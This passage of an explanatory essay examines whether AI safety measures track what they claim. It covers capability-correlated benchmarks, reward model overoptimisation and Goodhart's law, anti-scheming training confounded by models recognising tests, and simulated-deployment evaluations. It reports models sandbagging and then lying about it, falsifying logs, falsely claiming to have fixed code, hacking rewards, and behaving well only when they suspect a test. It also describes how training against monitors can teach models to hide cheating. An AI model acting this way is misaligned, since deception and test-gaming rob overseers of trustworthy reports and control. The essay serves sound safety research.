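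Desai and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none of the leading models of late 2026, and they used only single-exchange tests. They also didn't remove the effect of general capability before comparing safety benchmarks with one another, so some of the agreement between those benchmarks may come from capability.

### Checking a benchmark before people rely on it

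Desai and colleagues write that few, if any, benchmarks have been tested for construct validity. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read benchmark papers and found recurring problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. These problems undermined the papers' claims. Bean and colleagues warn that a weak link between a task and what it is supposed to measure can misdirect research and lead to poorly supported policies.

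Their review ends with eight recommendations and a checklist for new benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also ask that every new safety benchmark be published with its capabilities correlation. Calculating this used to require collecting results for dozens of models. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips to collect theirs, and they have published the data. A researcher can now run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings, which takes fairly little computing.

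A benchmark's correlation with general capability can change, so checking it once at publication is not enough. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may have measured something distinct in the models of its time, before its scores became almost indistinguishable from overall performance. They recommend recalculating the correlation as developers adopt new training methods.

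## Reward model scores and how far a proxy can be pushed

Developers mainly use the benchmarks in the last section to test models they have already trained. They optimize much harder for a reward model's score, because they use it to train the model it scores. Researchers can increase this optimization in small steps and see when the score stops tracking what it is meant to measure.

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. It then takes over the judging from people because it can score millions of answers cheaply. The chatbot in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

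If people marked down harmful answers, a higher score should mean a safer chatbot. But the reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, and it can be badly wrong about answers unlike the ones people compared. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores go with real quality early in training, but later the chatbot moves towards unfamiliar kinds of answer, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. Reward hacking means getting a high score in ways that the designers didn't intend.

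### An experiment with an artificial judge

Researchers need many human judgements to find out when a reward model stops being a good guide, and these are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, called the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

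They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a request and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, training it to write answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much the optimised chatbot's answers differ from the original's. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimised chatbot is to give it, then average over the optimised chatbot's answers:

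KL = Σ P(answer) × log[P(answer) ÷ Q(answer)]

P is the optimised chatbot's probability of giving an answer and Q is the original's. If the original refused a request half the time and the optimised one always refuses it in the same words, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

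With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the rise in the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first and β is how strongly further optimisation counts against it. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n curve, and the proxy score simply rises by one point for each unit of d:

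| d | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Stopping slightly early, at d = 4, still gives the chatbot 96% of the possible gain. At d = 6 its gold score is the same as at d = 4, but its proxy score is 50% higher.

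These constants are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers to each request. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. With α = 1, the peak falls within that range only if β is at least 0.16.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, and the gold score is back to zero at d = 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope. We also can't use d to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the chatbot much further for the same gain.

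Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

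Developers often add a KL divergence penalty to the reward to keep the chatbot close to the original. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't let the chatbot reach a better gold score at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The gold model is a proxy for people, and people's choices are a proxy for what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. With real people, optimisation can therefore exploit both the gap between the reward model and people's choices and the gap between those choices and what people want. The experiment measured only the first.

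### Four ways a proxy fails

The fall in the gold score is an example of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four different failures that the law covers.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. If a score equals the true quality plus some random error, choosing the highest score also favors lucky errors. A developer who trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the best refusal rate has probably chosen a version that scored well partly because of luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure.

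Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into unusual situations where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Suppose the safer medical answers in a reward model's training data tend to contain more warnings. A chatbot optimised heavily against that reward model may add so many warnings that a patient misses the one that matters. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect with answer length in other experiments, where optimised chatbots wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

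In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, careful developers may write longer safety documents and also build safer models. A law that required longer documents would then make the documents longer without making the models safer. The surrogate paradox in the heart drug trial was also a causal failure, made worse because the drugs themselves did harm.

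Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims responds to the metric. If a company pays outside testers for each jailbreak they find, some will submit many trivial variations of the same one. An AI system could also be the adversary, for example by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies, and they warn that their curves may not hold for stronger models.

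Noise alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never make the gold score fall. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which they associate with β.

### How much of a selected model's lead is real

We can calculate the effect of noise exactly in a simple case. Suppose a model's score is its true safety plus an error, the two are independent, and both follow a bell curve. If a model scores s points above average, its expected true advantage is

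s × Var(true safety) ÷ [Var(true safety) + Var(error)]

where Var is the variance, the usual measure of spread. If the variances are equal, this is s/2, so on average only half of a selected model's lead is real.

Suppose true safety and the score's error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a developer tests five versions of a model. The best of the five will score about 16.4 points above average, and about 8.2 of those points will be real. If the developer tests 500 versions, the best will score about 43 points above average. Half of that lead is still real, but the score now overstates the model's safety by about 21 points instead of about 8.

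The developer should still release the top-scoring version, because it is the most likely to be the safest, but should not publish the score that led to its selection. On a second test with new prompts, and so new errors, the version selected from five would have an average lead of 8.2 points. The developer could also reduce the error by using more prompts. If the error variance were a quarter of the variance in true safety, 80% of the lead would be real.

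### When the errors are rare and enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve, but much less rare when their distribution is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, an outstanding score is more likely to come from a huge error than from outstanding quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation of the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

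Heavy-tailed errors can also make the KL penalty ineffective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a chatbot can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful than it.

For example, suppose the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points with probability 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 points occur once in a billion answers. The optimised chatbot behaves like the original 99% of the time and gives one of these one-in-a-billion answers the other 1% of the time. Its average reward rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. If the chatbot gave even rarer answers with larger errors, and gave them less often, the divergence would shrink towards zero while the gain in reward stayed the same.

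If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the same trick would need a KL divergence of about 5,000, which any reasonable penalty would rule out. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality indefinitely. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice, and they point out that the penalty can't fully explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

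They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found their reward distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model would greatly overrate. Using the best text from that search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by 0.02 or 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, which are small and old by now, but they aren't proof, because a search can miss the worst errors.

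Other limits on how far a chatbot may move from the original can protect more of the gain. Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averages the squares over the original chatbot's answers, and subtracts one. It therefore penalises a huge increase in a rare answer much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the invented example, chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 and KL divergence is 0.15. If the errors have a finite variance, the average error can't rise by more than their standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a strict limit on this divergence also limits how much of a gain can be false.

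A limit's effectiveness also depends on what it applies to. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that a KL penalty on a system's individual actions can be ineffective, and propose limiting how much the situations it ends up in may change. For example, a coding agent might issue only ordinary commands and still end up deleting the company's backups. Comparing outcomes would reveal a large change that would barely show up when comparing single commands. Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence is still weak with heavy tails when developers apply it to outcomes.

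Developers can also train against many proxies at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training a system to do well under every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, which makes it harder for the system to exploit the errors of any one proxy. Developers still have to assume how strong that correlation is.

### Newer reward models

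The 2022 proxies learned from the judgements of a model far weaker than today's, so the results may no longer hold. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the basic design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to learn how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which the earlier work had left unclear.

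Their answer, leaving out constants, is that the gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The idea is close to the example of selecting a model from several versions. Looking at more candidates raises the best one's expected quality, but more and more slowly, and only as long as the data are good enough to tell which candidate is best. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data can't support any more optimisation.

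Adding comparisons therefore increases the safety margin very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiment, roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. So 500 times as much data supports about twice the KL divergence and a gain about 1.4 times as large.

The formula fitted the results well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. It still explained about 95% when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. However, plain log M did almost as well for that proxy, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a chatbot, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

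Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

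True quality doesn't always rise and then fall as a proxy is pushed further, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no harm. The paper also cites work from 2025 showing that, depending on the conditions, true quality can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer who knows only that a proxy is imperfect therefore can't predict which of these will happen.

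Sometimes the proxy improves with hardly any progress toward the true goal. In one case the same paper describes, a prompt change raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. The reward favored surface features of legal writing and did not penalize failing to commit to an answer. The paper proves that never committing is the best strategy under such a reward. After training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and avoided conclusions. Its reward rose on 84 held-out questions, but its correctness did not. The experiment is small, but any refusal test that ignores needless refusals has the same flaw.

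OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that as the company trained more capable models, they became better at exploiting errors in their tasks and reward functions. So although a larger reward model gives a chatbot fewer errors to exploit, a more capable chatbot may find more of those that remain.

### Keeping a measure out of training

Since training on a measure can make it unreliable, developers can reserve some measures for evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgements not used in training, as well as with adversarial prompts and safety tests. These checks have errors too, but the chatbot hasn't trained on them.

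The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, is a measure of this kind. A monitor can read it for signs that the model plans to cheat, but training the model against the monitor can teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

OpenAI therefore advises keeping the chain of thought out of the reward. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models. Under these guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that score a model's work during training should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning. A grader without that access can't reward a model for making its reasoning look innocent, but it also can't penalise an obvious plan to cheat unless the cheating shows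 in the work.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models' reasoning less useful to monitors, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. I find that moderately reassuring, but such damage is hard to rule out because its main sign would be reasoning that looks fine.

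Some pressure remains even if no grader sees the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company checks how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment. A developer who retrained a failing model until it passed this check would be selecting on the measure, which usually applies much less pressure than training on it. Picking the best of five models gives a KL divergence of only 0.8, by the same formula as for picking the best of five answers. But the pressure grows with every attempt, so a developer who reports a passing result should also report the number of attempts.

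Developers can also renew a measure by regularly collecting fresh human comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers and training a new reward model on them, so that the proxy covers the kinds of answers the chatbot now gives. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds would add βd log k to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example above, where the gold score had fallen back to zero at d = 7.4, four rounds would raise it to about 5.1. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. The formula also can't hold for ever shorter rounds, because the gains would then be unlimited.

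### When a higher score stops being progress

In the best-of-n example, optimisation makes the chatbot better up to d = 5. If the gold score stands for lower expected harm, the gains up to that point are progress. Beyond that point, further optimisation raises the proxy score but makes the chatbot worse, although it is still better than the original up to d = 10.

Researchers disagree about whether the stretch between d = 5 and d = 10 counts as reward hacking. Many use the term wherever pushing the proxy higher lowers the true reward, which includes everything past the peak. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable only if the system that scores highest on it does worse on the true reward than the original system. On the best-of-n curve, that means ending up past d = 10.

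I think both comparisons are useful, because they measure different things. At d = 8 the chatbot's gold score is 1.6 points above the original's, so its users are better off than if the developer had never optimised it. But the score is also 0.9 points lower than at d = 5, so users would have been better off still if the developer had stopped there. A developer who compares the new chatbot only with the original will truthfully report an improvement but miss the drop after d = 5.

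Developers can't locate the peak in true performance from the proxy score alone, because the proxy score keeps rising past it. Curves like those of Gao and colleagues promote progress by helping developers estimate when to stop, but only if developers also take some measurements closer to the true goal. When those measurements are few or noisy, developers should probably stop before the estimated peak, since stopping a little early sacrifices little performance.

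## Training against covert behaviour when models recognise tests

Fresh measurements can reveal that a developer has optimised a proxy too far, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Differences between the two are a serious concern when testing for deception, because a model that recognises a test could be honest only while it is being tested.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that after they trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, covert actions in their tests fell about thirtyfold. But the models also became more likely to mention that they might be in a test, which complicated a result that otherwise looked excellent.

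### How the researchers trained the models

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* studies scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Current models don't pursue secret long-term plans coherently enough for researchers to measure scheming itself, so the study used covert actions as a proxy. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

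*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk by one of the researchers, gives an example from o3, the larger of the two models. The researchers showed o3 a record of its own work in which it had deliberately underperformed, and asked whether it had done so. The set-up implied that a "yes" would count against the model and that nobody was reading its reasoning. o3 immediately recognised in its reasoning that the underperformance was deliberate and noted that it could lie, then answered "no".

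The researchers gave the models a set of tasks and a short list of rules, including a ban on covert actions and a duty to report any violation. They kept only the responses in which a model acted openly and referred to the rules in its reasoning, and trained the models to produce such responses without seeing the rules. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models' actions but not their reasoning.

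The training tasks were all of one narrow type, in which the model was given a job it couldn't finish without secretly breaking a rule. The right response was to decline and report the conflict. The researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that the model could finish honestly, so that it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

The tests were much more varied. Different researchers independently built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, covering sabotage, deliberate underperformance, cheating and false reports. The share of runs with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

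These counts are conservative. Researchers spent days reading the models' reasoning and counted a run only if the reasoning clearly showed an intention to deceive. The training may therefore have removed signs of that intention from the reasoning without stopping the covert actions. However, the speaker in the talk estimates that a looser count would roughly double every figure, both before and after training, which would leave the improvement at about thirtyfold.

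In some of the remaining failures, a model didn't mention the rules at all. In others, it cited them and lied anyway. Occasionally it made up a rule that required it to lie.

OpenAI also tried the training on conversations that resemble real use, where a typical failure is falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that it measured this differently, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the same proportional drop would have taken o3's covert actions from 13% to about 6%.

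### The same score from two different changes

The measured rate of covert actions is an average over runs in which the model suspects a test and runs in which it doesn't:

measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose the model acts covertly in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If s is 10%, the measured rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%. If s rises to 60%, the measured rate falls by about half, to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, even though the model is as deceptive as before in both situations.

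A real improvement can produce the same score. If the model still suspects a test in 10% of runs, and its rate of covert behaviour in the other runs drops to 5%, the measured rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5%, which is also 4.6%.

| | Suspects a test | Covert rate when suspicious | Covert rate when not | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Only suspicion changes | 60% | 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
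| Only behaviour changes | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4.6% |

In real use, where models would rarely suspect a test, the model in the middle row would act covertly about twice as often as the one in the bottom row. A developer who saw only the measured rate couldn't tell which model it had.

### How much of the improvement recognition could explain

Recognising a test did affect models' behaviour in the anti-scheming study. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed passages mentioning a test from a model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that also covers this study, calls the change statistically clear but only partial. One possible reason is that a model may still recognise the test after those passages are removed.

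The increase in *stated* recognition was small. According to the earlier talk, o3 clearly stated that it was in a test of its honesty or alignment in about 2% of runs before the training and about 5% after it. If o3 never acted covertly in runs where it stated this, its rate of covert action in the other 98% before the training must have been about 13.3%, to give 13% overall. If that rate had stayed fixed while stated recognition rose to 5%, the overall rate would have dropped by 0.4 percentage points. It actually dropped by 12.6 points, so the rise in stated recognition would explain about 3% of the drop.

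Test recognition that o3 does not state could explain more of the drop. But a change in recognition could explain the whole drop only if o3 recognised at least 97% of the tests after training, even assuming it had recognised none before.

The training could also produce the whole drop without changing how often o3 suspects a test. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes how a model could learn to be honest whenever it seems to be in a deception test. Perhaps o3 silently recognised most of the tests all along and learned to do this. Its rate of covert behaviour would then fall to almost nothing in runs where it suspected a test, but stay the same in real use. A small rise in how often o3 says it recognises a test is no evidence against this.

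The speaker thinks the rise in test recognition very likely can't explain all of the improvement. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of the new honesty depends on recognition that existed before the rise.

Hobbhahn reports that models' mentions of evaluations became more common even though the researchers had removed examples containing them from the training data. Ordinary training can have a much larger effect. OpenAI's post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that stated recognition in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of o3's development that trained only for capability.

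The same post describes a test of whether a model falsifies a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of the capability stage and o3's release, misbehaviour on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about who is checking.

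A model that recognises tests more often doesn't always behave better. In another test, where the model learns that a high score will block its own release, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs over the same period, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers can measure whether a model can identify tests when asked, whether it mentions them unprompted, or whether its internal activity differs between tests and real use. These measures often give different results.

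*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could identify tests. The models were shown 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had that company's highest score.

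Measuring test recognition has its own validity problems. All the models tended to classify transcripts written by Claude models as real use, so the choice of transcripts can change which model seems most aware of tests. Scores also depend on how the question is worded, and Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could lower another model's score by up to 0.08. They also stress that a model's ability to recognise tests is different from its tendency to consider whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion.

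How often a model says it is being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose internal activity partly distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. On a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model. A developer who searches a model's reasoning for the word "test" may therefore miss most cases where the model recognises one.

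Larger models seem to be better at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the difference between how models internally represent tests and real use grew steadily with model size.

Findings differ on how much stated awareness changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on reasoning models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, who found that this awareness makes models look safer than they are. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, as it did for o3.

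Some testers already decline to report results when a model shows high awareness of being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, which omits full results for scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often said that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to show what it would do in a real emergency. Heidari and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model for much the same reason.

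### Suppressing recognition inside a model

Anthropic faced the same question about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model did much better than its predecessors on tests of deception and other misbehaviour, but it also recognised tests much more often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the model said it recognised a test 10% to 15% of the time in Anthropic's behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research couldn't rule out that this recognition partly explained the low rates of deception.

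Anthropic tried to separate the two effects by suppressing patterns of the model's internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, then running the audits again. Some of these patterns had grown stronger on test scenarios during training.

In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, one scenario offers the model real user data marked "do not use" and a strong incentive to use it. The model normally refused to use the data. With the pattern for fake content suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. Across the audits, the model tended to misbehave more in settings where it mentioned tests less often, although the trend was noisy.

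Even so, Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave more often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of these experiments. This suggests that some of the improvement was real and that recognition made it look larger. The patterns also only weakly predicted which ordinary runs would go wrong, so recognition explains a small part of the variation between runs.

The experiment could understate or overstate the effect of recognising tests. If some recognition survived the suppression, the model may be worse in real use than these results suggest. But a model that can't represent something as suspicious may also behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests, since noticing that something is wrong is often part of behaving well. Anthropic also points out that the effect doesn't require strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind a model of its ethical principles.

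There is better evidence that suppression can work from a case where the researchers knew how the model behaved outside tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A model that learned to behave differently by accident may represent that behaviour in a way that is harder to adjust.

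The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, makes a simpler argument that the improvement was mostly real. Some test situations could easily occur in ordinary use, so the model could not tell it was being tested, and it improved in those situations too.

### Tests built from real conversations

That argument suggests building tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a conversation between a user and an older model, remove identifying details, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same check on the new model's real conversations to see whether the test predicted its behaviour correctly.

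Tests that simulate real conversations are very hard to tell from real use. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones.

These figures also bear on the 97% that o3 would have needed. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified 99.99% of transcripts from a set of scheming tests as evaluations, but its reasoning during the tests mentioned an evaluation only 26.8% of the time. A model can therefore be capable of recognising nearly every test of this kind. However, GPT-5.2 is newer than o3, and its answers to a direct question don't show how often it would have considered, unprompted, whether it was being tested.

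The forecasts were useful but far from precise. Williams and colleagues compared them with forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the difficult prompts did so 7 times. But for GPT-5.4, which behaved much like its predecessor in many ways, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change.

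The simulation's worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and they think they can reduce those differences.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original code and records of past tool use. When a model had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

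The main weakness of using realistic tests to detect scheming is that a model in an ordinary conversation rarely has both a reason to deceive and a chance to do serious damage. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Realistic tests are therefore good at measuring common, minor deception. Artificial scenarios can cover the rare, dangerous kind, but models can easily recognise them as tests.

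### What would separate the two readings

The training probably made o3 and o4-mini somewhat more honest. They improved on tests quite unlike their training tasks, usually cited the rules as their reason, and became less deceptive in conversations resembling real use. But the best estimate from conditions close to real use is a reduction of about half, for a different kind of deception, and the evidence doesn't support a thirtyfold improvement outside the tests.

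To find out whether the improvement carries over to real use, researchers could build opportunities for covert action into tasks taken from real use, and check that models label these tasks as tests no more often than they do ordinary traffic. They could then run o3 on the tasks with and without the anti-scheming training. If the untrained version acted covertly in 13% of runs and the trained version in 0.4%, the whole improvement would have carried over. If both acted covertly in 13%, the improvement would exist only in tests. If the trained version's rate were 6%, a little over half of the improvement would have carried over.

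Suppressing recognition in both versions would be a useful second check, because its errors have different causes from those of the first. Sorting the original runs by whether the model mentioned a test wouldn't be enough. A trained model that doesn't mention a test may not have recognised it, or may only have stopped saying so, and the runs without a mention may be easier in other ways.

Even if the improvement were entirely real, it would have prevented little harm in 2025. OpenAI says the models then in use had few opportunities to scheme in ways that could do serious damage. The training is more valuable as a method for later models that will have such opportunities, but that value depends on whether the models stay honest in rare, high-stakes situations. Nobody has yet built a test of those situations that a capable model wouldn't recognise.

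## Interpretability scores and the usefulness of the tools

If a model can recognise a test and behave well only there, researchers need evidence besides its behaviour to judge it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside the model. For several years, much of the field worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder, and newer versions kept scoring better on how faithfully they reproduced a model's internal activity.

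Like other improvements in measurement, a better score of this kind leaves the model under study unchanged, so it can at most promote safety.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a question mark or a mention of France.

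Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the list of activations and h holds the strength of each feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which turns most features off, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the features that are still on. The autoencoder learns the numbers in W and b by making this loss as small as possible:

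loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the features' strengths weighted by λ.

Researchers tracked both reconstruction error and sparsity because either is easy to optimize alone. Without the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly by using thousands of features at once, but nobody could interpret the result. With a huge penalty, it would turn every feature off and reconstruct nothing. So researchers usually compared autoencoders by their reconstruction error at the same number of active features, typically between 20 and 200.

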